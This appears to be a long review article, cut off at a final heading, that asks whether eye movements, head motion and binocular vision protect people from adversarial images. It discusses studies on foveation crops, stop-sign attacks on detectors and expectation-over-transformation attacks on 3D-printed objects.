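# Do Eye Movements and Changing Viewpoints Protect Human Vision from Adversarial Attack?

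## How people sample a scene, and what attacking their vision would mean

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a recognition system give a wrong answer. The idea comes from machine learning, where artificial neural networks are programs that learn to label images from many labelled examples. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make such a network label it "ostrich" when any person would see a school bus. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. People do not obviously make such mistakes, and nobody has settled why.

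One possible explanation is that constantly changing views protect human vision from adversarial attack. A network usually receives a single still grid of pixels. A person's eyes jump several times a second, the head shifts, the brain compares images from the two eyes, and the light changes. Researchers use the term active sensing for gathering visual information by moving the eyes, head or body and choosing where to look next. Active sensing gives the brain a long sequence of different views. A view is the image that reaches the eye or camera from one position, direction and distance, under particular lighting.

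### Jumps, pauses and the sharp centre of vision

A fixation is a pause, usually a fraction of a second long, during which the eye rests on one place. A saccade is the fast jump to the next fixation, at speeds of up to 500 degrees a second in one of the definitions that *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* collects. (Degrees here measure visual angle. A thumb at arm's length covers about two.)

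Cronin, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs*, recorded the eye movements of 100 students as each viewed 100 photographs for 12 seconds apiece. The students made an average of 2.74 fixations a second, the average fixation lasted 298 milliseconds, and the average saccade covered 4.58 degrees. The photographs were 1,024 pixels wide and filled 26.5 degrees of the visual field, so a typical saccade moved the gaze about 177 pixels. Rates differ between tasks. *Individual and ensemble perception in naturalistic scenes* reports 4.23 saccades a second when people had 3.2 seconds to look at a scene, and 5.93 when they had 0.8 seconds.

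A saccade shifts the whole image across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The parts of a painted pattern keep their places relative to one another, so a saccade by itself reveals little about the shape or material of the surface underneath. But it changes which part of the pattern the viewer sees sharply.

Sharp vision comes from the fovea, the small central part of the retina. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* gives its standard width as about 5 degrees, but notes that vision scientists who speak of "foveal vision" often mean only the innermost 1.4 degrees or less. According to *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*, 8 to 10 per cent of the visual cortex is devoted to a central patch that makes up 0.01 per cent of the retina. Away from the centre, acuity and contrast sensitivity fall, and objects can be farther apart and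 still make each other harder to recognise, according to *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020).

Visual acuity falls steeply with distance from the point of fixation. In *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision*, ten adults could just make out a gap of 2.32 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) in a shape 2.5 degrees from fixation. At 15 degrees they needed a gap of 11.36 arcminutes, which is about seven pixels on the photographs that Cronin and colleagues used. A viewer looking at the other side of the picture should therefore miss a change that alternates from one pixel to the next. Elsayed and colleagues make the same point about adversarial changes in general, arguing that changes that require high acuity in the periphery cannot affect what a person perceives.

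Even in 12 seconds, people look directly at only a small part of a picture. Cronin and colleagues drew a 2-degree window around every fixation, and the windows from one trial together covered about 13 per cent of the scene. The viewer's purpose strongly affects where they look. In an early experiment that Cronin and colleagues recount, a participant who had to estimate the ages of the people in a painting looked almost only at their faces. When viewers can move their eyes freely, an attacker using a fine-grained change has to guess where they will look. Otherwise, the change must be coarse enough to work in blurry peripheral vision.

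### Movement within a fixation

The eye also moves during a fixation. It trembles, drifts and makes miniature saccades, or microsaccades, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, put at roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes. The centre of vision can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest of these shifts the image by an amount the eye can resolve. Duchesne, Bouvier and colleagues (2012), in *Maxwellian Eye Fixation during Natural Scene Perception*, found mean movements of about 4 to 6 arcminutes in eight people looking at landscape photographs. This figure is rough, because they noted that they might have measured their eye tracker's noise, and their check with a better instrument had only two participants.

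The eye drifts faster than these distances suggest, because it doubles back on its own path. *The visual system does not operate like a camera* (Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues, 2025) gives average drift speeds of 40 to 50 arcminutes a second in tasks that need fine vision, and more than a degree a second when the head is free to move.

Rucci and colleagues argue that this jitter, known as drift, raises sensitivity to fine detail in particular. They note that an image fades when an experimenter holds it still on the retina, and that retinal cells respond most strongly to change. If they are right, drift helps people see a faint, fine-grained pattern near the centre of gaze, rather than smearing the pattern and so weakening an attack. Their article replies to the vision scientist Gur in an ongoing dispute. Gur holds that the image the eye receives on landing from a saccade drives all of perception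 and that drift serves no purpose. Both sides would presumably agree that drift alone gives the viewer very little information about depth or material, since a painted pattern and its surface move across the retina together.

### What a second viewpoint or a new light reveals

Changing the viewpoint itself reveals an object's shape and material. For example, a flat disc painted with shading and a white highlight can look like a billiard ball from one spot.

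When a viewer steps sideways while looking at one point, things nearer than that point and things farther away move in opposite directions on the retina, as *Modeling depth from motion parallax with the motion/pursuit ratio* describes. This relative motion is called motion parallax. The middle of a real ball bulges towards the viewer, so it shifts against the ball's edge, while the markings on the flat painted disc all move together. Even head movements of a few millimetres influenced perceived depth in work cited by Li, He and colleagues (2025) in the review *Depth Perception Based on the Interaction of Binocular Disparity and Motion Parallax*.

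Parallax is a poor guide to the depth of isolated objects, though. *Optic Flow* describes an experiment in which observers could not reliably judge the relative depth of nine separate discs at three distances. It contrasts this with a study of textured surfaces, in which most observers correctly reported that the surface sloped, though some got the direction wrong. An adversarial pattern is also a texture, so printing one on the disc may well make it easier to see that the disc is flat.

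Having two eyes also gives a viewer different views of a scene, without any movement. Each eye receives a slightly different image, and the brain recovers depth from the difference, called binocular disparity. Li and colleagues point out that a one-eyed viewer who moves sideways by the distance between the eyes gets an equivalent shift in the image.

Disparity also carries information about material. The highlight on a real billiard ball is a reflection of the lamp, and it appears to float behind the surface because each eye sees it at a different place on the ball. In *'Proto-rivalry'*, Muryy, Fleming and Welchman (2016) rendered potato-shaped objects that mirrored real surroundings, and copies with the same reflections fixed to the surface like paint. The two versions were practically indistinguishable when viewed with one eye, but the painted version looked matte when viewed with both.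 The painted highlight on the disc would presumably also fail to look glossy.

Muryy and colleagues also made objects whose reflections broke the laws of optics, including one in which they reversed the reflected rays for the left and right eyes. When 13 observers picked the glossiest object, they chose the reversed version about as often as the true mirror, and an exaggerated mirror more often than either. The visual system seems to respond to how hard the two images are to fuse, whether or not the difference between them is physically possible. An attacker who controls a separate image for each eye could exploit this, but a painter could not, because paint stays on the surface for both eyes.

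Highlights also slide over a surface as the viewer moves, while markings stay put. In *Enhancement of Glossiness Perception by Retinal-Image Motion*, Tani, Araki and colleagues (2013) had nine people rate the gloss of a bumpy sphere on a screen while they either kept still or swayed 15 centimetres from side to side. The sphere looked glossier when its image changed as it would for a moving viewer, and glossiest when the change matched the person's own sway. The extra gain from real head movement was small, and it was not statistically significant in the direct comparison across all levels of shininess.

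In Lee and Smithson (2017), *Motion of glossy objects does not promote separation of lighting and surface*, observers watched a sphere change colour and judged whether the surface or the light had changed. Motion between the markings and the highlights neither improved nor worsened their answers, though it should have helped them tell the two apart. So, at least in some tasks, a moving viewer can receive the evidence that would separate surface from light and still not use it.

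The light on a scene can change even when the viewer stays still. *Temporal dynamics of daylight perception* mentions clouds, wind in a tree canopy and, above all, the height of the sun as causes. Todd (2024) explains in *A tutorial on the physics of light and image shading* that the shading on a matte surface depends on the direction of the light, not the direction of view. Moving a lamp therefore shifts the dark side of a real ball but not the dark side of the painted disc.

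A change in lighting also alters the colours of a print, because a matte surface reflects a fixed proportion of the light that arrives at each wavelength. People only partly compensate for this. *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* draws on more than 60 measurements and gives a typical score of about 0.74, where 0 means no compensation and 1 means that surface colours look the same under any light. An attack that relied on exact colours would have to allow for the colour shift that people don't compensate for.

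### What an attack is

The best-known adversarial example, which Elsayed and colleagues reproduce, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon. The attacker has added a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixels. Each change is smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, which is too small for a standard image file to record because it stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Even when magnified enough for people to see, the pattern has no structure that they can recognise.

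Researchers measure a perturbation's size by epsilon, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the scale from 0 to 255, epsilon in the panda case is below 1. Elsayed and colleagues used an epsilon of 32 in their main test on people, so a pixel with a value of 120 could end up anywhere between 88 and 152. Viewers could notice changes of that size, but the researchers chose them to be small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the object correctly.

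Formally, let X be the original picture, X′ the altered one and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the X′ that minimises

−log P(t | X′), subject to |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where P(t | X′) is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. An attacker who has the network's internal parameters can solve this by computing gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change would raise the probability of the wrong label, and how strongly. The attacker nudges all the pixels accordingly, computes the gradients again and repeats.

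Because nobody can compute gradients through a brain, an attack on human vision has to be a transfer attack, which is designed on one system and used on another whose workings the attacker can't access. Transfer attacks can succeed because different networks often make the same mistakes, and a perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. Elsayed and colleagues designed their attack on ten networks at once. They put a layer in front of each network that blurs the image away from the centre, roughly as the eye does.

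They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and the perturbations influenced their answers. In recordings by Cronin and colleagues, viewers took 285 milliseconds on average to make their first saccade. The experiment thus prevented large eye movements while the pictures were visible, as its designers intended, so it doesn't show what would have happened if people had been able to look around.

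It is harder to say what counts as an error when people are the target. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example need not be invisible or conflict with human judgement, since either requirement would make an attack on people impossible by definition. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture, and they assume that the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. This assumption is easy to accept if viewers still give the original label when they have plenty of time. If those viewers also gave the wrong label, one could just as easily say that the attacker had changed what the picture shows. A solid object such as the painted disc does not raise this doubt, because it is flat even if people say otherwise.

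### Pictures, objects and responsive displays

How much movement can do for the viewer depends on what the attacker has altered.

When a person looks at a flat picture, the eye still jumps and the fovea still takes in one part at a time, but head movement and the second eye contribute much less. *Binocular Information Improves the Reliability and Consistency of Pictorial Relief* notes that motion parallax, disparity and focus then provide information about the picture's surface, not the scene in it. A photograph of a panda is flat both before and after the attack, so its flatness cannot expose the attack. People also still see depth in the photograph despite its flatness. *From pictures to reality* cites a range of experiments in which people perceived as much depth in pictures with two eyes as with one, even though disparity contradicts the depicted depth when both eyes are open.

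A fixed object in the world is a harder target. An attack on it has to be physical, made with a real print, sticker, object or light, and every source of information described above can work against it. The object stays the same as the viewer walks around it, so one design has to work from every view. Results from pictures may not carry over to this setting, since *Effect of Pictorial Depth Cues, Binocular Disparity Cues and Motion Parallax Depth* found that adding disparity and parallax to a pictured scene markedly changed how light its surfaces looked.

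A responsive display changes its content according to the position of the viewer's eyes or head. Vision laboratories have used simple ones for years. Tani and colleagues switched between 151 images of their sphere as the viewer's head moved, one for each millimetre of travel. *Color Constancy in Two-Dimensional and Three-Dimensional Scenes* used 32 images and a sliding chin rest, and all the observers agreed that an ordinary monitor gave an impression of depth. Whoever programs such a display decides what head movement will reveal. A display that tracks the eyes could also change the picture during a saccade, when vision is less sensitive.

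Much of what people look at is a flat picture on a phone, a television, a poster or a printed page. An attacker who controls the pixels of that picture doesn't have to consider how it would look from behind, but still can't control the viewer's distance, the light in the room or the path of the eyes. The common claim that any attack on people must be physical, because they see through their eyes rather than receiving a file of pixels, therefore fits fixed objects best.

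There are three views on how much this movement matters. The first, hypothesized by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, is that a moving observer resists attack because a change to the image has to keep causing the same error across a stream of different views. The second is that movement only makes an attack harder, because an attacker can plan for it. One way to do this is expectation over transformation, which means designing a perturbation to work on average over many views. The third is that human resistance comes from something other than movement, such as how the brain learns and represents objects, and that most of it would remain if the eyes stayed still.

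## The view that a moving observer is protected

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed this view as a hypothesis about people, but the detailed argument for it comes from work on neural networks. If the features that identify an object survive a change of viewpoint but the perturbation does not, the observer recovers the right answer just by continuing to look.

Two groups argued that movement protects an observer from adversarial attack. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, cropped and shifted adversarially altered photographs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs and drove towards them. Their reasoning has held up better than their results, which are dated because the networks they tested are obsolete and later attackers learned to plan for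 movement.

### Why moving a picture weakens the attack

Luo and colleagues used "foveation" to mean cutting out part of a picture and resizing it to fill the network's input. Everything outside the crop disappears, so this is much simpler than what the eye does. They tested three networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images with 1,000 kinds of object. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels (top-5 accuracy).

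Their explanation starts from the score that a network gives to the correct label. Close to a picture of an object that it recognises, a network behaves almost as if it multiplied each pixel value by a fixed weight and added up the results. If x is the picture, e the perturbation and w the list of weights, the score of the attacked picture is

f(x + e) ≈ w·x + w·e.

The attacker chooses e to make the second term strongly negative. No single pixel has to change much, because small negative contributions from across the image add up. The input to AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks, consists of about 155,000 numbers (227 × 227 pixels in three colours).

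Now let T be a crop or a shift. Moving the attacked picture has the same effect as moving the object and the perturbation separately and then adding them, so

f(T(x + e)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(e).

The network was trained on photographs of objects at many positions and sizes, so it gives a moved object about the same score, and the first term hardly changes. But a perturbation doesn't look like an object, and the network never learned to respond to it the same way wherever it appears. Once the perturbation moves, its highs and lows no longer line up with the weights, so the second term shrinks.

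As a toy case, suppose the weights along a row of pixels alternate between +1 and −1, and the perturbation alternates between −1 and +1. The change at every pixel lowers the score, but if the perturbation moves one pixel to the side, every change raises it. Real perturbations are less regular, so a move would more often leave a mixture of harmful and helpful changes that largely cancel out.

Luo and colleagues found that the weighted sum is a good description only near a recognised object. A perturbation confined to the background reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points less than one confined to the object. The network's score for the perturbation alone was unrelated to the change that the same perturbation caused in the photograph's score. A cropped picture may therefore be too far from the original for the same w to apply to both. Their most direct evidence does not depend on w being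 the same, because they measured the object's score and the perturbation's contribution both before and after the crop. The crop changed the perturbation's contribution more.

The table gives top-5 accuracy, in per cent, under an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation to each photograph that causes an error.

| Network | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then cropped to the object | Attacked, then three crops at salient places |
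|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| VGG | 85.4 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |

The researchers cropped to the object using a hand-drawn box. A program that predicts which places stand out chose the centres of the three crops for the last column.

These conditions favour the defence, because weakening the smallest perturbation that causes an error even slightly is enough to undo the attack. Luo and colleagues also tested perturbations of a fixed strength, with an average change of 5.3 per pixel. Cropping to the object then raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.7 to 54.0 per cent, compared with 81.9 per cent for the same crop without an attack. The perturbation therefore still caused errors on more than a quarter of the photographs.

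They also worked out how much larger a perturbation has to be to cause an error after the crop. In the text, they give the figure as about 5 times for the attack in the table, and 5 to 8 times for another attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. But their own table of ratios gives roughly 8 to 26 times for the first attack and 3 to 6 times for the second, depending on the network and the crop. The crop stops helping once the perturbation is large enough to hide the object, since the object is just as hidden in the new view.

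### The attacker has to commit first

Luo and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows which crop will be used can design a perturbation for it. When they cropped each photograph to the object and then attacked the crop, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 1.75 per cent, and perturbations of a given size did about as much damage as they did to whole photographs. Cropping therefore protects a network only when the perturbation was designed for a different image.

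They replied that the observer can always use another crop. When they shifted the crop slightly, cutting off part of the object and including some background, AlexNet's accuracy rose back to 76.8 per cent.

This reply depends on the order of play. Whoever paints a sign or prints a poster has to finish it before anyone looks at it, and the observer chooses a view afterwards. Let A(e, T) stand for how well perturbation e works in view T. The attacker wants A to be high and the observer wants it to be low. A general result about such games says that

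max over e of [min over T of A(e, T)] ≤ min over T of [max over e of A(e, T)].

The attacker commits first on the left, and the observer commits first on the right. An observer who chooses well is never worse off for going second.

The observer's gain under this inequality can be zero. If a single perturbation works in every view, it doesn't matter who goes first. Luo and colleagues showed that there is always another crop to try, but not that the attacker can't have prepared for it. The left side of the inequality also assumes that the observer picks the most revealing view. Someone who doesn't know that a sign is an attack has no reason to pick that view, and will find it only by luck or because their movement happens to cover many views.

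### Stop signs seen from a moving car

A moving car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles, whether or not anything seems wrong with the sign. Lu and colleagues argued that this variation was enough to defeat the attacks of the time. They attacked the detector YOLO. A detector is a network that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each one and labels it. They made attacked versions of 100 photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like seeing a real sign from a few metres away. They allowed large changes to the images, with an epsilon of 51 for their simplest attack, to show that even strong perturbations would fail.

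Lu and colleagues' main example is the iterative attack, which builds up the perturbation in small steps. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65 per cent of the clean printed signs and 29 per cent of the attacked ones, a ratio of 45 per cent. At 1.5 metres it detected 28 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 96 per cent. The ratio, whose rise Lu and colleagues took as evidence that distance corrupts the perturbation, rose because YOLO detected far fewer of the clean signs from farther away, not because the attacked signs became easier to detect.

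Their second measure, the "destruction rate", supports them better. It is the share of attacks that stop working on the printed sign, and it rose from 32 per cent at 0.5 metres to 86 per cent at 1.5 metres. These percentages match 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28, so the measure appears to include only signs whose clean print YOLO could detect at that distance. Among those signs, the attack worked less often from farther away. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 28 signs that YOLO could detect at 1.5 metres were presumably the clearest ones, and some of them may have resisted the attack at 0.5 metres too.

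Lu and colleagues also reported an attack that worked better from farther away. It was one of a second set of perturbations, which they designed on a separate network that only classifies traffic signs, using 30 photographs. The detection rate relative to clean signs fell from 70 per cent at 0.5 metres to 23 per cent at 1.5 metres, and the absolute rate fell from 47 to 7 per cent. They suggested that these perturbations were coarser and so showed up better from a distance. They concluded that each attack works best at a particular distance and gets weaker on either side of it, which is a more careful claim than that distance protects the viewer.

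The researchers then fixed prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. In one run, the detector labelled an attacked sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. The researchers attributed the two mistakes to low resolution and ordinary error. In a laboratory test, YOLO consistently labelled an attacked sign as a toilet from one camera angle at about 20 centimetres, but labelled it correctly from other angles.

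From results like these, they proposed that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames. They expected the first frames to be classified correctly because attacks are weaker from far away. But a coarse pattern that works best from a distance, as in their own counter-case, would fill the vote with wrong answers before the car got close.

Other researchers objected at once, including Ian Goodfellow, who wrote much of the early work on adversarial examples. He pointed out in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the perturbations clearly interfered with the detector, and the results at 0.5 metres support him. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO wasted much of its effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs, so a better attack might have done more damage. David Forsyth, a co-author of the paper, told Quartz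 that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

### Why a network's errors should be fragile

Three months later the same group made a stronger argument. Evtimov and colleagues had built physical stop signs that fooled a classifier from many distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that team's pictures and videos. Both detected the adversarial signs about as well as real ones.

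Their explanation resembles Luo's. Evtimov and colleagues had cut each sign out of the picture and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. A tight crop makes near and distant signs the same size and removes much of the slant, so the classifier's input changed very little when the camera moved. A detector must also locate the sign, and its boxes are never exact. The perturbation therefore reaches the labelling stage at a slightly different position each time, much as it did when Luo and colleagues shifted their crop.

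Lu and colleagues also asked why a perturbation should ever survive a change of view. A good network mislabels very few ordinary test pictures, yet an attacker can find a mislabelled picture close to almost any correctly labelled one. They imagined the mislabelled pictures as forming thin tubes or bubbles in the space of all possible pictures. When a camera moves around a flat sign, two angles and the distance change, so the views of the sign form a three-dimensional sheet in that space. An attack that works from every viewpoint needs the whole sheet to lie among the errors, and there is no obvious reason why a network's errors would be arranged that way.

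They considered one possible answer, that training on many views of each object gives the mistakes the same structure as the correct responses. They thought this was unproven and preferred the simpler explanation that tight cropping had removed the problem. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

That was true in October 2017, but by December Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made such objects themselves, as they reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). A few months later, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that made a detector miss a real stop sign from varying distances and angles.

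The December paper also contains some of the best evidence that small perturbations are fragile. In a test on digital images of faces, the researchers designed a small perturbation to work on 60 video frames at once, and the detector missed the face in all 60. But it found the face in 16 of 20 video frames they had not used, so the perturbation mostly failed on new views. With a much larger perturbation, the detector found the face in only 1 of those 20.

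Lu and colleagues suggested a reason for the difference. A tiny perturbation works by adding up many small numerical effects, and any change of view upsets the sum. A large, visible one works as a pattern that the network recognises, so the tolerance to position and size that the network has learned for real objects applies to it too. If they are right, Luo's argument applies to perturbations that look like noise but not to those that contain something like a picture of an object. This would also explain the puzzle about the sheet, since an object-like pattern would keep causing the same error as the view changes, just as a stop sign keeps looking like a stop sign.

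Nobody seriously disputes that ordinary perturbations are fragile. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, replied to the July paper within days and confirmed this part of it. A network that had labelled a picture of a cat as a desktop computer labelled it a tabby cat again when the picture was enlarged by 0.2 per cent, which is less than one pixel on a picture 300 pixels wide. But he disagreed about attackers who plan for movement, because he had made a version that still fooled the network when it was rescaled and rotated. By the end of October, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) had extended the idea to solid objects such as a 3D-printed turtle.

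### Moving by chance and checking on purpose

The observers discussed so far move in two different ways. A car passes through many distances because it is driving down a road, and the eye drifts because it can't keep still. Both movements would happen whether or not there was an attack, and an attacker can predict them. The attacker only needs to know roughly which positions the camera or the eye is likely to be in, not exactly where it will be. A car approaching a stop sign is especially predictable.

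Deliberate checking is different because the observer chooses each look in response to what they have just seen. Someone who doubts that the painted disc is a billiard ball steps to one side to check. To fool them, the attacker has to account for the views that would expose the trick as well as the common ones. Acting after the attacker should help the observer most here. But deliberate checking requires some reason for doubt, which a good attacker would try not to give.

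Choosing where to look can help even when the observer does not suspect an attack. Luo and colleagues compared three crops at salient places with three crops of the same size picked at random from a standard set. At the fixed strength described above, AlexNet scored 49.9 per cent with the salient crops and 40.2 per cent with the random ones, and VGG scored 52.3 and 33.9 per cent. Without an attack, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point on both networks. The advantage might not hold against an attacker who tried to draw the crops, or a person's gaze, to the wrong place. Luo and colleagues remarked that the perturbations left the choice of salient places intact because nobody had designed them to disturb it.

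The protection also depends on how the observer combines the separate fixations. At the rate that Cronin and colleagues measured, a person makes about 33 fixations in 12 seconds. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on each fixation, independently of the others, the chance that it succeeds on all 33 is about 3 per cent. An observer who needs only one good fixation is therefore fairly safe, but one who goes by the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Assuming independence also favours the observer, because an attack that has succeeded on 10 fixations will probably succeed on later ones too.

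*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial traffic-sign systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. This is a newer and better version of the argument from many frames than the majority vote of 2017. But the same memory would presumably make it easier to make the system register a sign that isn't there, since one false detection could be enough.

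It is not obvious which rule people follow. One look from the side should settle what the painted disc is. But if a photograph of a cat looks slightly like a dog wherever the eye lands, no single look will settle it, and more fixations may only repeat the error.

### What the view predicts for people

If movement protects people, an attack that influences them in a brief flash should lose most of its effect when they can look around. Elsayed and colleagues used brief flashes, so their study did not test this prediction. A fair experiment would show the same picture for the same time to people who keep their eyes still and to people who move them freely. If the prediction is right, the perturbation should cause fewer errors in the second group. The viewing times need to match because extra time also lets the brain do more processing on a single steady view.

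If Luo is right, an attack that uses a fine, noise-like pattern should stop working once the viewer's gaze shifts, but one that uses a coarse pattern resembling part of another object should keep working. It should also be harder to fool people with a solid object than with a flat picture.

Luo and colleagues thought that networks which combine several fixations, as people do, might resist attack better, but they called human robustness a remaining puzzle. They suggested that people might benefit from looking at salient places and from having coarse vision around the point of fixation, which suppresses the background.

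Some adversarial patterns survive movement. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN, with changes so large that a person would probably notice them. The paper says that people would probably still not be fooled, but it doesn't test this. A driver who stood still and looked once would almost certainly read the sign correctly. Movement can't be the reason, because the driver hasn't moved and the pattern survives movement anyway.

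## The view that movement only raises the price of an attack

In their July 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could construct an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical effect. Athalye's quick reply used expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye and Sutskever (2017) described in a few pages in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. In 2018 Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published a much longer version under the same title, which extended the method to solid objects.

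Their work supports the view that movement adds conditions an attack must satisfy but does not make the attack impossible. The attacker needs a larger perturbation, more computation and more knowledge of the observer. How safe a moving observer is then depends on how much more of these the attack requires.

### Planning for many views at once

An ordinary attack raises the probability of a wrong label for one still image. EOT raises it on average over a whole range of views. Let X be the original picture or object, X′ the altered one, and v(X′) the image that reaches the camera in view v. If t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the X′ that maximises

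average over v of [ log P(t | v(X′)) − λ · d(v(X′), v(X)) ].

The first term rises as the network assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. In the second term, d measures how different the altered and original versions look in the same view, and a larger λ penalises that difference more heavily. The 2018 paper measures the difference in a colour space called LAB, where equal distances look roughly equal to people. The 2017 paper limits the difference to a fixed epsilon instead of penalising it.

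The attacker solves the problem in a loop:

1. Choose the range of views. For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues allowed scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, any shift that kept the picture in the frame, and some change in brightness and noise.
2. Draw a few views at random from that range and compute how the altered picture looks in each.
3. Run the network on each of these images, take the log-probability of the wrong label, subtract the penalty and average the results.
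4. Compute the gradient of that average, and nudge every pixel of the altered picture in the direction that raises it.
5. Draw new views and repeat.

A few views are enough for each round because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Their average gradient is a rough estimate of the right direction, and the errors tend to cancel out over many rounds.

Drawing new views each time also covers views that a fixed list would miss. Athalye and Sutskever tried three ways of making a network label a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every enlargement from one to five times. An ordinary attack worked only at the original size. An attack designed for enlargements of exactly one, two, three, four and five times worked at those sizes but failed in between. EOT, which drew sizes at random from the whole range, worked throughout. They changed only the pixels in a box around the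 cat, each by at most 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale.

That test used one cat and one wrong label. A larger test in 2018 used 1,000 flat pictures, and the network gave the attacker's label in an average of 96.4 per cent of randomly drawn views.

EOT maximizes the average log-probability of the wrong label across views, so an attack can score well without succeeding in every view. The attacker still has reason to improve the weakest views, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. Suppose one design gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 in nine views and 0.001 in a tenth, while another gives it 0.5 in all ten. The even design has the better average, −0.69 against −0.79. But if the uneven design reached 0.01 in its weak view, its average would be −0.56, and the attacker would do better to choose it, even though an observer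 who found the weak view would not be fooled.

### From flat pictures to solid objects

An attacker who paints a solid object controls its surface, not the image that reaches the camera. A graphics program connects the two. For a given position of the object and the camera, each pixel shows particular spots on the surface, so the image is

v(x) = Mx + b,

where x is the list of colours on the surface, M records how much each spot contributes to each pixel, and b is everything else, such as the background. M changes when the camera moves, but it doesn't depend on the paint. The attacker can therefore work out which changes to the pixels would help, and pass them back through M to find the matching changes to the paint. A spot on the far side of the object contributes nothing to the current view, so only other views affect how the attacker paints it.

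The attacker can treat lighting and printing errors as further variation between views. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues let the brightness halve or double, let each colour channel vary separately by up to 30 per cent, and added some noise. They needed this much variation because their 3D printer reproduced colours badly. They expected a more accurate printer, or a better model of its errors, to allow a smaller perturbation.

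They tested 200 simulated objects, each in 100 random poses and with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They also printed a turtle designed to make the network classify it as a rifle and a baseball designed to make the network classify it as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each. The table gives the percentage of views in which the network gave each kind of answer.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
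|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simulated objects (average) | 83.4 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Printed turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Printed baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a moving camera is safe, but the photographs don't support labsix's announcement that the network classified the objects as a rifle or an espresso "at every angle". The attack on the baseball failed to produce "espresso" in 41 of 100 photographs. The success rate also varied a lot among the simulated objects, with an average of 83.4% and a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points.

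When the attack missed its target label, though, the network still seldom identified the object correctly. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often called the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". An observer who went by the majority of views would be wrong about both objects. An observer who needed only one correct view would have a fair chance with the baseball, provided they could tell which view was correct.

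The network correctly labelled the unaltered simulated objects in only 68.8 per cent of views, presumably because some poses were unusual. A person turning a plain baseball over in their hands would recognise it much more reliably.

The range of distances was also narrow. The simulated camera could turn to any angle around the object, but its greatest distance was only 1.2 times its smallest. A car that approaches a sign from 50 metres away and passes it at 5 metres covers a tenfold range. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work outside the views the attacker chose. The researchers photographed the turtle and baseball while walking around them and moving them up and down, so they avoid calling those viewpoints random.

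Later attacks have kept using the method. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) accounts for traffic signs tilted by up to 35 degrees and as small as 18 pixels across. It includes only effects with well-justified ranges, because the search has trouble finding a working example when the transformations are too complex. In *VIPA* (2026), the attacker designs a pattern for several simulated views together, projects it onto an object, and then photographs the scene from viewpoints not used in the design. Projection removes the need to paint the object, but the attacker still has to plan for where the camera might be.

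### What an extra view costs

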